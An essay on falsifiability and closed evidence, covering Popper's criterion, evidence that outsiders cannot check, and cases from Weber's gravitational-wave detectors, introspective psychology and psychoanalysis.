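# Falsifiability and closed evidence: theories only insiders can assess, and how outsiders can evaluate them

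## Falsifiability, public testing and closed evidence

A theory or other claim about the world is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, whereas no weather could contradict "It will rain here tomorrow or it will not." The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) introduced the term "falsifiability" in the 1930s to separate the theories of empirical science from other kinds of statement. People now use it in textbooks, court cases and ordinary argument, often as a rough test of whether somebody is making a serious claim at all.

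Calling a theory falsifiable is less helpful when only some people can make the observation that would test it. A company may hold the only data on how its product performs, or a specialist may see something in an image that others cannot. Evidence that outsiders cannot examine is closed evidence, and the people who can examine it are insiders. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled an extreme case from his youth in Vienna, where followers of certain theories found them obviously true once their eyes were open and took everyone else's doubt for a refusal to see. An outsider facing such a claim needs to find out both whether any observation would count against it and whether anyone other than its supporters could make that observation.

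### Popper's definition

Popper sought a criterion to separate the empirical sciences from mathematics, logic and metaphysics, which he called the problem of demarcation. The common answer at the time was that science works by induction, inferring general laws from particular observations. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his main book on the subject, Popper rejected this answer because seeing any number of white swans does not justify the conclusion that all swans are white. A single black swan, however, is enough to deduce that the conclusion is false. Popper based his criterion on this asymmetry, that particular observations can contradict a universal law but never prove it.

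The exact definition of falsifiability uses the concept of a basic statement. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959; German original 1934) uses this term for a statement that some observable thing or event is present at a particular place and time, such as "There is a raven in the space-time region *k*." The class of basic statements includes every statement of this form that anyone could make, true or false, so many of them contradict one another.

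A theory is then falsifiable if it divides this class into two subclasses, neither of them empty. One holds the basic statements that the theory forbids, which Popper calls its potential falsifiers. The other holds those that it permits. In symbols, if *B* is the class of all basic statements and *F*(*t*) the class of those that contradict the theory *t*, then a consistent theory *t* is falsifiable exactly when *F*(*t*) ≠ ∅. (The demand that the permitted class be non-empty too keeps out self-contradictory theories, which forbid everything.)

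Most theories make observable predictions only when combined with a description of the circumstances. If a theory *t* and initial conditions *r* together imply a prediction *p*, the potential falsifier is "*r* and not-*p*". In Popper's example, *r* is "there is a pointer at the place *k*" and *p* is that the pointer is moving, so the falsifier is "there is a pointer at rest at the place *k*", which anyone nearby could report.

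For Popper, a theory is empirical if it forbids some observations. He tried the seemingly simpler criterion that a theory is empirical whenever it yields particular statements about the world, but gave it up because untestable principles can meet it. "Every occurrence has a cause", added to "a catastrophe is occurring here", yields "this catastrophe has a cause", yet no observation of the catastrophe could contradict the principle. A theory asserts nothing about the observations it permits, not even that they will happen. Popper therefore wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say".

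Some claims that look bold are unfalsifiable on this definition. One of Popper's later examples is the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. If someone performs it and no devil appears, they may have left out a detail. Another is the view that all human actions are selfish, since a believer can suppose a hidden selfish motive behind any act of kindness. Popper thought such claims belong outside empirical science, but he did not think them meaningless.

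### What falsifiability is not

Whether a theory is falsifiable does not depend on whether it is false. In the 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) notes that Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is wrong but remains a good empirical hypothesis. Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional is also falsifiable because it conflicts with any number of conceivable observations, though every experimental attempt to produce one had failed by then. The statements that would contradict a theory, its potential falsifiers, do not have to be true. Popper's example is the statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. He says there was no such swan, but "All swans are white" is still falsifiable because the statement contradicts it.

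Popper requires much more for a theory to count as actually falsified. Investigators must accept some basic statements that contradict the theory, and these must support a claim about a reproducible effect, so a few stray reports are not enough.

A theory can be falsifiable even if no one can currently carry out the test. Popper defines falsifiability as a logical relation between a theory and a class of statements, and he says explicitly that a falsification need not be feasible in practice. String theory, a proposed fundamental theory of particle physics, shows how easily people confuse falsifiability with practical testability. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, notes that string theory departs from existing theories only at extremely high energies, where tests that its proponents would accept are not feasible and may never be. This is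 a serious objection to the evidence for string theory, but the theory is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, provided that it forbids something definite at those energies.

People also confuse a theory's falsifiability with the attitude of its supporters. Marxism is the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that Marxism began as a properly predictive theory, and that when its predictions failed, its followers saved it by adding assumptions made up for the purpose. The original theory was still falsifiable, because it ruled out certain outcomes, though the version its followers ended up defending can fairly be called a different theory.

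The line between the theory and the attitude is blurry in one case. Suppose someone sees a black swan and replies that it cannot be a swan, since being white is part of what a swan is. He has removed black swans from the list of possible observations, and relative to that shortened list, "All swans are white" is unfalsifiable. Popper responded by requiring anyone who puts a theory forward as empirical to describe at least some conditions under which they would give it up. This requirement applies to people, and it is useful to remember when those people are also the only ones who can examine the evidence.

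### Testing between persons

Popper also made a demand on observations. He wrote in the *Logic* that scientific statements are objective in so far as people can test them "inter-subjectively". A more convenient name for this is public testability, which means that anyone who takes the necessary trouble can check an observation, whatever they believe about the theory being tested.

Popper argues that being certain of a statement, even so certain that every doubt seems absurd, gives science no reason to accept it. If a physicist gets a striking effect in his own laboratory but can't tell others how to reproduce it, Popper calls it an "occult effect" and doesn't count it as a discovery. He adds that we don't take even our own observations quite seriously until we have repeated them.

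The web page *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces a passage from Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that calls an experience public if everybody who takes the trouble can repeat it, in contrast to private aesthetic or religious experience. The next sentence of the passage describes the people who can repeat an experiment as those who have "learned the technique" of understanding and testing scientific theories. The trouble may therefore include years of training, and public testing has never meant testing by people without it. But if the trouble included coming to believe the theory first, the test would have little value.

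A claim can be falsifiable without being publicly testable. Suppose a woman owns a locked steel box and claims that every marble in it is red. Her claim is falsifiable because a blue marble in the box would prove it false. But she has the only key and will not lend it, so nobody else can check, and if the claim is false, she may be the only person who ever finds out. If she opens the box in front of a crowd, the claim and the observations that would falsify it stay the same, but other people can now make those observations.

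Popper did not keep the two ideas fully apart. His definition of a basic statement in the *Logic* requires that the event it reports be observable and that other people be able to test the report. On a strict reading, a theory that forbids only private observations therefore has no potential falsifiers and is not falsifiable. This does not affect the marbles example, because marbles are ordinary objects, visible to any observer who is, in Popper's phrase, "suitably placed in space and time". The stranger cannot check them only because he is not suitably placed. The strict reading matters only for observations that a second person could not make from any position.

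### Three kinds of closed evidence

So the box represents only one of at least three ways evidence can be closed. An outsider who mistakes one for another will ask for the wrong remedy.

Withheld evidence is evidence that outsiders could assess if they had it. If a drug company keeps the patient records from its trials private, for example, any competent statistician could check its conclusions if given the records. The obvious remedy is for the company to disclose them or, failing that, to let someone else examine them and report back. If the company does neither, outsiders can still look for indirect evidence. Popper considers a man who travels to New York to check a report of white ravens in the zoo and learns on arrival that the birds have died. The man can question witnesses and read documents, which means relying on other facts that people can test. Outsiders can investigate a drug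 company in the same way, though the company may well have employed most of the witnesses and written most of the documents.

Outsiders can see skill-dependent evidence but can't interpret it. A radiologist may find an early tumour on a chest X-ray where the patient sees only grey. Disclosure wouldn't help her, because she already has all the evidence. She could train as a radiologist, which takes years, or she could check the radiologist's accuracy as she would an instrument's, by finding out how often his readings agreed with what surgeons or pathologists later found. Popper briefly mentions this kind of check. Scientists rely on certificates issued by testing departments, he notes, and if a doubt arises they can measure the reaction times of the experts who carried out the tests.

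Experience-dependent evidence is the hardest of the three for outsiders to assess. Suppose a meditator reports a state in which the sense of being a separate self disappears. She is hiding nothing, but she has no equivalent of a radiologist's film that others could learn to read. Someone else can take up the practice and may reach a state they describe in the same words, but nobody can compare the two states directly. Scoring her reports as one would score a radiologist's is not straightforward either, because there is no answer key.

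Outsiders can treat a meditator's report as something to explain. Popper wrote that his own feeling of conviction could enter science only as a psychological hypothesis, from which a psychologist may deduce predictions about his behaviour and then test them. Likewise, if the meditator's state is real and has effects, others ought to be able to measure some of them. Popper had no great hopes of this, and wrote that the standards for testing such hypotheses between persons were "certainly not very high", given the psychology of his day. A successful prediction about her behaviour may support the claim that she was in an unusual state, but it is not evidence for or against a further claim that the state revealed something about the world, such as that the self is an illusion.

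In real cases, evidence is often both withheld and hard for outsiders to interpret. A hospital may refuse to release scans that most people could not read. Publishing them would help other radiologists but do little for the patients, who would still have to decide which radiologist to trust.

### Does falsifiability mark off science?

Many philosophers doubt that falsifiability can do what Popper designed it to do. One reason comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued early in the twentieth century that a theory can never be tested on its own. To derive a prediction *p* from a theory *T*, the experimenter needs auxiliary assumptions *A*, such as that the instrument works, that nothing outside is disturbing the result, and that the sample is correctly labelled. If *p* turns out to be false, it follows only that *T* and *A* are not both true, so a determined defender of *T* can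 always blame *A*.

Popper accepted this logic. He wrote that no empirical theory is falsifiable in the sense that it can be conclusively proved false, and he complained in 1982 that an entire literature rested on confusing that sense of the word with his own. His reply was that scientists follow rules of method that exclude made-to-order rescues. Two episodes he mentions show how scientists assign blame in practice. In the 1920s the physicist Dayton Miller repeated Michelson's experiment on the speed of light at Mount Wilson and got a positive result, where others, and he himself earlier, had got a negative one. Later tests were negative again, and physicists blamed *A*, attributing Miller's figures to unknown sources of error. When Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, roughly one in twenty thousand bounced back. This was almost incredible, though not logically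 impossible, on J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which the positive charge is spread through the whole volume. But the particles kept bouncing back at a steady rate, and Ernest Rutherford, who had accepted Thomson's model, blamed *T* and gave the model up.

In both cases, repeating the test did much to separate refutations from excuses. This makes the Duhem problem worse for anyone dealing with closed evidence. If the woman with the key reports a blue marble, a defender of the claim can say that the lamp was tinted or that she opened the wrong box. Someone standing next to her could check the lamp. The stranger outside can't check the marble or the lamp, so he can't independently tell a refutation from an excuse.

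The other main objection is that falsifiability lets in too much. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, pointed out that flat-earthers, astrologers and water diviners all count as scientific on Popper's criterion, so long as they name some observation that would change their minds. They still count after their claims have been refuted, because the criterion requires only that the claims be refutable. Showing that a claim is testable therefore doesn't show that it deserves belief. Norton uses dowsing as an example. Its predictions were definite enough for a German ministry to pay for a test of 500 dowsers in 1986, and it has repeatedly failed under strict standards. He also finds the criterion too narrow in places. Nobody could have ruled out an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen by searching the whole universe, but suggesting that one exists did not make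 someone a crank.

Laudan concluded that philosophers should stop asking what makes a belief scientific and ask instead what makes it well founded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* says the debate revived after a volume of replies. But Boudry (2013) argues that telling science from pseudoscience is still a real problem, while the border between science and fields such as philosophy or history matters little.

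The outsider's problem does not depend on who wins that dispute. Learning whether radiology is a science does not help a patient decide whether to believe a radiologist. Laudan advised looking at a claim's "empirical and conceptual credentials", but when the evidence is closed, outsiders cannot inspect the empirical credentials. If anything, his criticism makes the problem more pressing, because it removes the shortcut of judging a claim by whether it counts as science.

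Falsifiability still works well for a narrower purpose. Before asking whether the woman with the key is honest or has good eyesight, the stranger can ask her what she would have to see in the box to give up her claim. If she answers "a blue marble", he knows what to ask a witness about. If she cannot name anything, getting the key would not help him test the claim.

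## Is a theory unfalsifiable if only insiders can check it?

Suppose the woman with the locked box starts lending out her key, but only to people with good colour vision. The first borrower reports a blue marble. The woman replies that anyone who sees blue in there must be colour-blind, and takes the key back. If she answers every such report this way, nobody will persuade her that she is wrong, however many blue marbles the box contains.

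A sceptic might generalise from her to every theory that only insiders can check, and call them all unfalsifiable. The argument would run as follows:

1. A report counts against the theory only if it comes from a competent observer.
2. The people who hold the theory decide who is competent.
3. They take any report against the theory as proof that the observer is incompetent.
4. So they will never recognise a refutation.

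The argument is valid, but it applies to far fewer theories than the sceptic supposes. Almost everyone accepts that observers should be competent. A hospital would not change a diagnosis because an untrained visitor saw nothing wrong on the X-ray. A theory's own community also normally decides who is competent. Physicists, for example, examine physics students, and most examiners believe the physics they test.

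A community cannot recognise a refutation of its theory if it treats every contrary report as proof that the observer is incompetent. Recognising a refutation requires a competent observer who reports something that contradicts the theory, and under this rule anyone who makes such a report counts as incompetent. This is true whoever judges competence. A government board that followed the rule would also shut out every refutation, while a community of believers that did not follow it could refute its own theory.

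### Independent and circular rules

A qualification rule is a standard for who counts as competent to assess the evidence for a theory. It is independent if someone can apply it without assuming that the theory is true, and circular if passing it requires agreeing with the theory.

Suppose an astronomer claims that a certain star has a faint companion, just visible to the naked eye. She first tests volunteers on Mizar, a star in the Plough, and keeps the fifty who can make out Alcor, the fainter star beside it. This eyesight test is independent of her claim. If forty-five of the fifty then see nothing next to her star, that counts against her claim. But if she decides that only people who can see the companion have good enough eyes, she is left with five observers who all agree. They would also all agree if there were no companion and they had imagined it, so their agreement is worthless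 as evidence.

Even the circular rule does not always make the theory unfalsifiable. "This star has a companion" would still be false if the star had no companion, and the rule only stops her group from noticing. Her claim becomes unfalsifiable if she changes it to "Every competent observer sees the companion" and defines a competent observer as one who sees it. It then means only that everyone who sees the companion sees it, which no observation could contradict.

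A society that admits only people who already believe its theory is an in-between case. Its reports will be biased, but a believer can still see something that changes his mind. The deciding factor is whether he keeps his standing when he says so. An outsider who understands nothing of the subject can often find out what happened to members who reported unwelcome results, and whether any who lost their standing had failed a test that loyal members also had to take.

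### Robinson Crusoe's observatory

In chapter 23 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper considered a case with only one insider. The chapter answers the sociologist Karl Mannheim and, as *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) describes, the Marxist doctrine that class interest and historical situation determine what people believe. Popper objected that such doctrines let people dismiss critics without answering them. A Marxist can blame an opponent's disagreement on class bias, and a psychoanalyst can blame it on repression.

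Popper imagines that Robinson Crusoe has built laboratories and an observatory on his island and has unlimited time to use them. Crusoe writes many papers, all based on observation and experiment, and his conclusions happen to match those of scientists elsewhere. Popper still calls this "revealed science" and thinks Crusoe's success is nearly as accidental as that of a clairvoyant who dreams a correct scientific book. Crusoe's theories are falsifiable, and he may try hard to refute them, but he has nobody to check his results or correct the prejudices his own history has given him. He also never has to explain his work to someone who has not done it, and Popper counted such explanation as part of scientific method.

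One of Popper's examples is reaction time. Astronomers used to time a star as it crossed a wire in the telescope, and each observer had a characteristic delay. Crusoe would have trouble discovering his own delay because he has no one to compare himself with. Astronomers discovered theirs because their timings disagreed. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, took such a disagreement as a sign of bad work and dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook, who recorded stars about eight-tenths of a second later than Maskelyne did. Some twenty years later Friedrich Bessel, an astronomer in Königsberg, learned of the episode, compared experienced observers with one another, and found that they differed too.

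If Crusoe had twenty companions who shared his upbringing and convictions, they could discover his reaction time, since theirs would differ from his, and they would force him to write clearly. They would be much less use against a prejudice they all shared, because twenty people who make the same mistake for the same reason are hardly better evidence than one. Popper attributed scientific objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of many scientists, and like-minded companions may supply only the friendly part. *Popper on scientific objectivity* reproduces a passage in which he expects a scientist who thinks his theory unassailable to provoke his competitors into attacking it.

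Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, quotes Popper as accepting public control even when it is "limited to a circle of specialists". Jarvie finds this too easy, pointing out that scientific institutions are firmly closed to the inexpert and that Popper said little about the rival parties inside them. Crusoe's companions seem to lack such rival parties. One of Jarvie's examples is the cosmologists who defended the steady-state theory against the Big Bang for years. Few laymen could have judged the dispute, but both sides included trained cosmologists with strong reason to look for the other's mistakes.

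### Tart's trained observers

The psychologist Charles Tart wanted insiders to test claims that outsiders might not even be able to understand. He was writing about altered states of consciousness, which he defined as changes in the overall pattern of mental functioning that feel radically different from the ordinary state. In *States of Consciousness and State-Specific Sciences*, Tart (1972) describes a man on LSD who tells an investigator that the two of them are one and that there are no separate selves. The investigator writes down that the subject is confused about his identity, while the subject thinks something must be wrong with an investigator who cannot see the obvious. Each applies a circular qualification rule, treating the other's failure to agree as a sign that he is unqualified to judge.

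Tart proposed getting past this with "state-specific sciences". Investigators would train to enter a particular state, agree among themselves that they had reached it, and then observe, theorise and check one another's work from inside it. He thought meditation, lucid dreaming, self-hypnosis and intoxication with marijuana or LSD were promising candidates, because people in these states can still decide to carry out an experiment. A theory in such a science would predict that one kind of experience will follow another under specified conditions. Outsiders could not replicate the observations, but Tart thought conventional science had the same limitation, since he could not walk into a modern physics laboratory and confirm its results, and training a conventional scientist takes four to ten years.

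Tart's rule for failed replications is the best part of his proposal. If a second investigator sets up the described conditions but does not have the described experience, Tart concludes that the first investigator described something wrongly or overlooked an essential condition. The rule avoids circularity because it faults the original report rather than the dissenter. Meditators who followed it could refute a theory about meditation without outside help.

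Other parts of the paper make the rule easy to evade. Tart says that nobody can yet specify what adequate training would be, and that some people probably lack the innate characteristics to complete it. A group could therefore dismiss any awkward report by saying that the person who made it was badly trained or unsuited to the work. Tart does not recommend this, but he offers no test of training that would prevent it.

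Tart raised several objections himself. People in altered states often feel that they are perceiving the truth directly, and may lose any wish to question it. He answered that investigators would have to learn to distrust the obvious. He also saw that one person's illusion can spread to others in the same state and produce "a kind of false consensual validation". His only long-term solution was to require that predictions be verified in experience. But the same people would do the verifying in the same state, so whatever spread the illusion could also spread the predicted experience. Some experiences, he added, may be impossible to communicate at all. In such cases he was willing to allow a science with a single practitioner, like the one Popper imagined for Robinson Crusoe, though he expected it to be weaker than one whose members could check each other.

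Tart also considered whether he was merely describing religion. He replied that most religions use altered states to support beliefs their members already hold, and that those beliefs then shape the experiences that seem to confirm them. A scientist would have to keep re-examining the beliefs. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the investigators' attitude, which outsiders can't easily check.

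Jonathan Shear also objected. He thought that what ultimately matters is whether the insights or skills gained in an altered state are valid, and according to Tart, he wanted to judge them by their value for ordinary concerns. In a note printed with a later copy of the paper, Tart agreed that it is good if being a mystic makes someone a better mathematician. But he said ordinary criteria cannot evaluate a mystic's insight that the universe is intelligent and harmonious, which is why trained insiders need to compare notes.

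Trained meditators could establish, by comparing their experiences, that a certain practice leads to a feeling of cosmic harmony. Their agreement would not settle whether the cosmos is harmonious. The same distinction applied in the earlier example of the meditator and the self.

Sleep researchers later found an independent way to check whether someone had entered one of the states on Tart's list. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Keith Hearne in England and Stephen LaBerge in California asked lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, to signal during the dream by moving their eyes in an agreed pattern. Instruments recorded the signals and showed that the dreamer was in REM sleep at the time. An outsider who has never had a lucid dream can read that record and confirm that the sleeper was a qualified observer. Nobody has found as simple a check for mystical union. FindCenter's *Future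 Psychenauts with Charles T Tart*, a later interview, describes his ambition of founding state-specific sciences as "not yet realized".

### Skills that nobody can write down

Tart's trouble in specifying the right training also arises outside the study of altered states. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued that all science depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but cannot fully put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making things up. After weeks of looking at pictures while a radiologist talks about them, he begins to see the lungs, a skill no manual could have taught him.

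If nobody can write down an expert's skill, outsiders have no checklist for judging the expert. According to Jarvie, Polanyi concluded from this that scientific institutions have to be hierarchical, with senior scientists judging junior ones, because expertise has legitimate authority and no standard exists outside it.

This concedes too much to the senior scientists, because outsiders can test a skill that its holder cannot explain. Anyone can see whether a cyclist stays upright, though she cannot say how she keeps her balance. A hospital can likewise score the student's readings, as it would any radiologist's, even if neither he nor his teacher can say how he arrived at them. Tacit knowledge leads to a circular rule only when the only evidence that a student has learned the skill is that he now agrees with his teacher.

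In the same book, Polanyi discusses how a system of belief can protect itself, using the example of the poison oracle of the Azande, a central African people whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had studied. When the oracle contradicted itself, the Azande said that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or that witchcraft had interfered. Polanyi thought scientists often explain away awkward results in much the same way, and are often right to do so.

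### Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied tacit knowledge in physics laboratories, found that scientists trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, never succeeded from published instructions alone and needed contact with someone who had already built one. But nobody disputed who had succeeded, because a working laser could burn concrete. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins's book *Changing Order* moves from these lasers to gravitational waves, where nobody knew in advance what success would look like.

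Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders that weighed more than a tonne. He hung each cylinder in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into a voltage. A passing wave should make a cylinder vibrate very slightly, but heat does this constantly, so Weber looked for moments when two cylinders about a thousand kilometres apart vibrated together. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, he shifted one cylinder's record in time relative to the other's and counted the coincidences again. He found more coincidences without the shift than with it, and in 1969 he announced that he had evidence of gravitational waves.

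Other groups built detectors and mostly found nothing. Weber could say that their detectors were not good enough, and they could say that his was recording noise. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarises the circle that Collins saw here and called the experimenter's regress: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Physicists could not tell whether a good detector should show a signal or silence without already knowing whether strong gravitational waves reach the Earth, which is what they needed the detector to find out.

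Weber's critics reasoned in the same circle. Signals as strong as his implied that the galaxy was losing energy at a rate most astronomers thought impossible, so physicists had reason to distrust his detector before they had examined it. They may have been right, but they were still judging an instrument by whether its result agreed with theory.

Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls that he began his fieldwork among these physicists in 1972 and first set out the argument in 1975. He held that replication alone could not settle the matter, because each replication raised the question of whether the experimenters had done it properly. According to Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter’s Regress*, Collins's interviews showed that some of the reasons for doubting Weber had nothing to do with evidence, and that the critics disagreed about the rest. On this view, physicists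 settled the matter by reaching an agreement that the experiments did not determine.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that physicists can reasonably escape this problem by calibrating the instrument. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin holds that calibration lets them validate a result independently of how they interpret it. Experimenters feed the detector a signal of known size and see whether it responds. Weber's critics did this by giving the cylinders small electrical pulses, and their method of analysing the output picked out these pulses better than Weber's method did. They could run this test without knowing whether gravitational waves were reaching the Earth.

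Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, one that his method was better at finding. Some of the critics then ran his method on their own data and still found no effect.

Collins accepted that calibration had hurt Weber's case but denied that Weber was logically required to submit to it. An electrical pulse is a fair substitute for a gravitational wave only if the two affect the cylinder in the same way, and Weber could have held out longer by rejecting that assumption. Collins is right about the logic because, as Duhem pointed out, a scientist can always blame an assumption behind a test. But Weber would then have had to explain how the waves differed from the pulses, and his explanation would have been a new claim for other physicists to test.

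The critics also had evidence that did not depend on any substitute signal. Weber had reported coincidences between his detector and one run by another group, at Rochester. The two laboratories turned out to have labelled their records in different time zones, so he had been comparing data recorded more than four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused those coincidences, since a wave crosses the distance between the laboratories in a few thousandths of a second. Weber's method had found an excess where, by his own standard, there should have been none, so even a physicist who fully believed in his waves would have had to admit that something was wrong with the analysis.

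Unlike the woman with the key, Weber's field had checks that could go against either side, and enough people outside his laboratory could apply them. Physicists did sometimes judge detectors by the results they wanted, and Collins showed that such checks never compel agreement. But a theory is open to refutation by insiders as long as a contrary result can count against it, and Weber's critics kept their standing as physicists when they failed to detect his waves.

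Later gravitational-wave physicists applied the calibration test to themselves. In September 2010, five years before the first confirmed detection, a small team secretly added an artificial signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before the team revealed at a meeting in March 2011 that the signal was artificial. The exercise showed that the physicists could find a faint signal of the predicted kind without knowing that anyone had put it there. Collins's point about substitutes still applied, because the signal had the shape that general relativity predicts, and the exercise could not show that they would have caught a wave of some unexpected kind.

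## Trained observers as the only witnesses: introspection and psychoanalysis

Physicists could test Weber's detector by feeding it a pulse of known size, but psychologists cannot put a known thought into someone's head and check whether the person reports it accurately. In the early twentieth century, two groups of researchers still based theories of the mind on evidence that only trained people could supply. Experimental psychologists trained observers to describe their own thinking, while psychoanalysts relied on what patients told them and on what they had learned from being patients themselves. In both cases, critics suspected that the training was producing the evidence.

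### Thinking without images

Around 1900 many psychologists hoped to break experience down into elements, as chemists had done with matter. Edward Titchener, who ran the laboratory at Cornell University, held that every conscious experience consists of sensations, images and simple feelings. An image could be a mental picture, the sound of a word in one's head or a faint feeling of moving one's lips. Titchener's theory was falsifiable because it ruled out thoughts that contained none of these elements.

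Observers at Würzburg in Germany, where Oswald Külpe directed the laboratory, soon reported such thoughts. In Karl Marbe's experiments of 1901, they lifted two weights, said which was heavier, and then described what had gone through their minds. They mentioned various sensations and images but could find nothing that made the experience a judgement. A few years later, Karl Bühler read difficult questions and aphorisms to his observers, who answered yes or no and then described how they had reached their answers. They often reported knowing exactly what they were thinking while no word or picture was present. Külpe was one of Bühler's main observers, so the head of the laboratory was also a witness in the dispute.

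At Cornell, Titchener's students ran their own experiments and told observers to describe the experience itself separately from what they were thinking about. Their observers also had thoughts that at first seemed to contain no images, but when they looked more closely they usually found something, such as a fleeting word or a slight tension in the muscles. The dispute spread well beyond the two laboratories. Angell's 1911 paper *Imageless Thought* described "one considerable party of psychologists" who claimed that much of our thinking goes on without any discernible image.

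Each side could explain the other's reports. Titchener accused the Würzburg observers of the "stimulus error", which means reporting the object of an experience instead of the experience itself. For example, someone who says "I was thinking of Berlin" has named a city but not described a thought. Külpe's side could reply that Cornell trained its observers to look for images, and that finding an image did not show that it played any part in the thinking, just as a man may hear a clock ticking while he adds up a bill. Wilhelm Wundt, who had taught both Külpe and Titchener, rejected Bühler's method altogether because he thought nobody could concentrate on an unexpected question and observe his own thinking at the same time.

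Any of these criticisms could have been right, but nobody could check them without more introspection. If a Cornell observer found no image, he could always look again, and nobody had said how faint an image had to be to count as absent. Titchener's theory ruled out imageless thoughts, but a psychologist who accepted it could attribute every report of one to incomplete introspection.

### Watson's complaint

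John B. Watson, an American psychologist who worked mainly with animals, complained in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913) that when a psychologist failed to reproduce a colleague's finding, the colleague blamed his untrained introspection, whereas a chemist would suspect impure chemicals. By this standard, an observer who could not find several degrees of clearness in his attention was introspecting badly, and so was one who found his feelings reasonably clear, because feelings were supposed never to be clear. A footnote gave the quarrel over imageless thought as a current example. Watson predicted that unless psychologists gave up introspection, they would still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have the quality of "extension".

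Watson was too kind to the other sciences. Maskelyne blamed his assistant's eye before anyone thought to compare good observers, and physicists spent years blaming each other's gravitational-wave detectors. Criticising an observer is fair if there is an independent test of his competence, and Watson described one for colour vision. If he suspected that a man could not tell two lights apart, he would punish him for responding to one but not the other, keep swapping their positions, and see whether he learned to avoid the punishment. This works without relying on the man's word because the experimenter controls the lights, whereas neither Külpe nor Titchener could control whether a thought had an image in it.

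Watson concluded from this that psychologists should stop studying consciousness. That goes much further than his complaint, since observers who cannot settle whether a very faint image is present may still be reliable about whether they have a headache. Watson himself had not quite given up introspection. In another footnote he recalled once believing that his mental images were as clear as things he actually saw, and said that closer examination, presumably by introspection, had led him to deny having such images at all.

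### Had the observers really disagreed?

Eighty years later, Monson and Hurlburt (1993), in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, argued that the observers had mostly agreed with one another. According to Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, the Würzburg psychologists believed they had discovered a new element of thinking, while Titchener believed that a well-trained observer could always find at least a faint image. An observer from Würzburg or from Titchener's laboratory might have said that a thought seemed to come without words or pictures. The psychologists disagreed about how to explain such reports.

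If this is right, psychologists abandoned introspection partly because it failed to answer a theoretical question that the reports could never have settled. But report and theory are hard to separate here. "There was no image" and "there was a very faint image" are different reports, and the Cornell observers had been trained to keep looking until they could give the second.

Russell Hurlburt also had a stake in the result, because he had been collecting similar reports himself. His volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at random. When it sounds, they note what they were experiencing at that moment, and an interviewer questions them about it within a day. In a study of thirty American students that Hurlburt and Akhter describe, 22 per cent of the sampled moments included a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. The rate for individual students ranged from zero, for eight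 of them, to 80 per cent. If people differ this much, the small groups of observers at Würzburg and Cornell may simply have thought in different ways.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers suspects that these volunteers are guessing. In his view, they have no conscious thought to observe at that moment, so they quickly and unknowingly work out what they were probably thinking. Hurlburt and Akhter answer that wordless thought would be a strange guess, because many volunteers believe it is impossible and are uncomfortable reporting it. That is a good answer, but it does not rule out the influence of the interviewers, who often decide that a volunteer's early reports of inner speech were mistaken. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an interviewer could lead a volunteer towards wordless thought, and they want independent researchers to repeat the work.

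Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who wrote a book with Hurlburt in 2007, is more pessimistic about introspection. Hurlburt and Akhter cite that book on how hard it is to tell an extremely faint image from no image. Elsewhere Schwitzgebel has argued that long-running disagreements about what thinking feels like show that people are poor judges even of their current experience. If so, the similarity between the Würzburg and Cornell observers' reports should reassure us less than Hurlburt hopes, because both groups may have been wrong.

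### Who may judge psychoanalysis

Sigmund Freud, a Viennese physician, founded psychoanalysis in the 1890s. He held that neurotic symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue come from wishes and memories that a person has repressed, or pushed out of consciousness. His patients said whatever came into their heads, a procedure called free association, and he interpreted their words as clues to what they had repressed.

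Psychoanalysis presents outsiders with every kind of closed evidence at once. In the first of his *Introductory Lectures*, given in 1915, Freud told his audience that they could not sit in on a treatment. Patients would not speak freely in front of a stranger, so the audience would have to learn about psychoanalysis "by hearsay". Even with a full transcript, they would have needed training to interpret it. In the preface to *An Outline of Psycho-Analysis*, published in 1940 after his death, Freud wrote that only someone "who has repeated those observations on himself and on others" could form a judgement of his own.

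Freud's requirement resembles a scientist's invitation to repeat an experiment, but a trainee analyst repeats the observations with the help of an experienced analyst who already accepts the theory. The theory also includes an explanation of doubt. Freud called a patient's opposition to an interpretation "resistance", and he thought some of his critics showed it too. If a trainee finishes his analysis unconvinced, his teacher can therefore conclude that the analysis did not go deep enough. An analyst who always reasoned this way would be applying a circular qualification rule.

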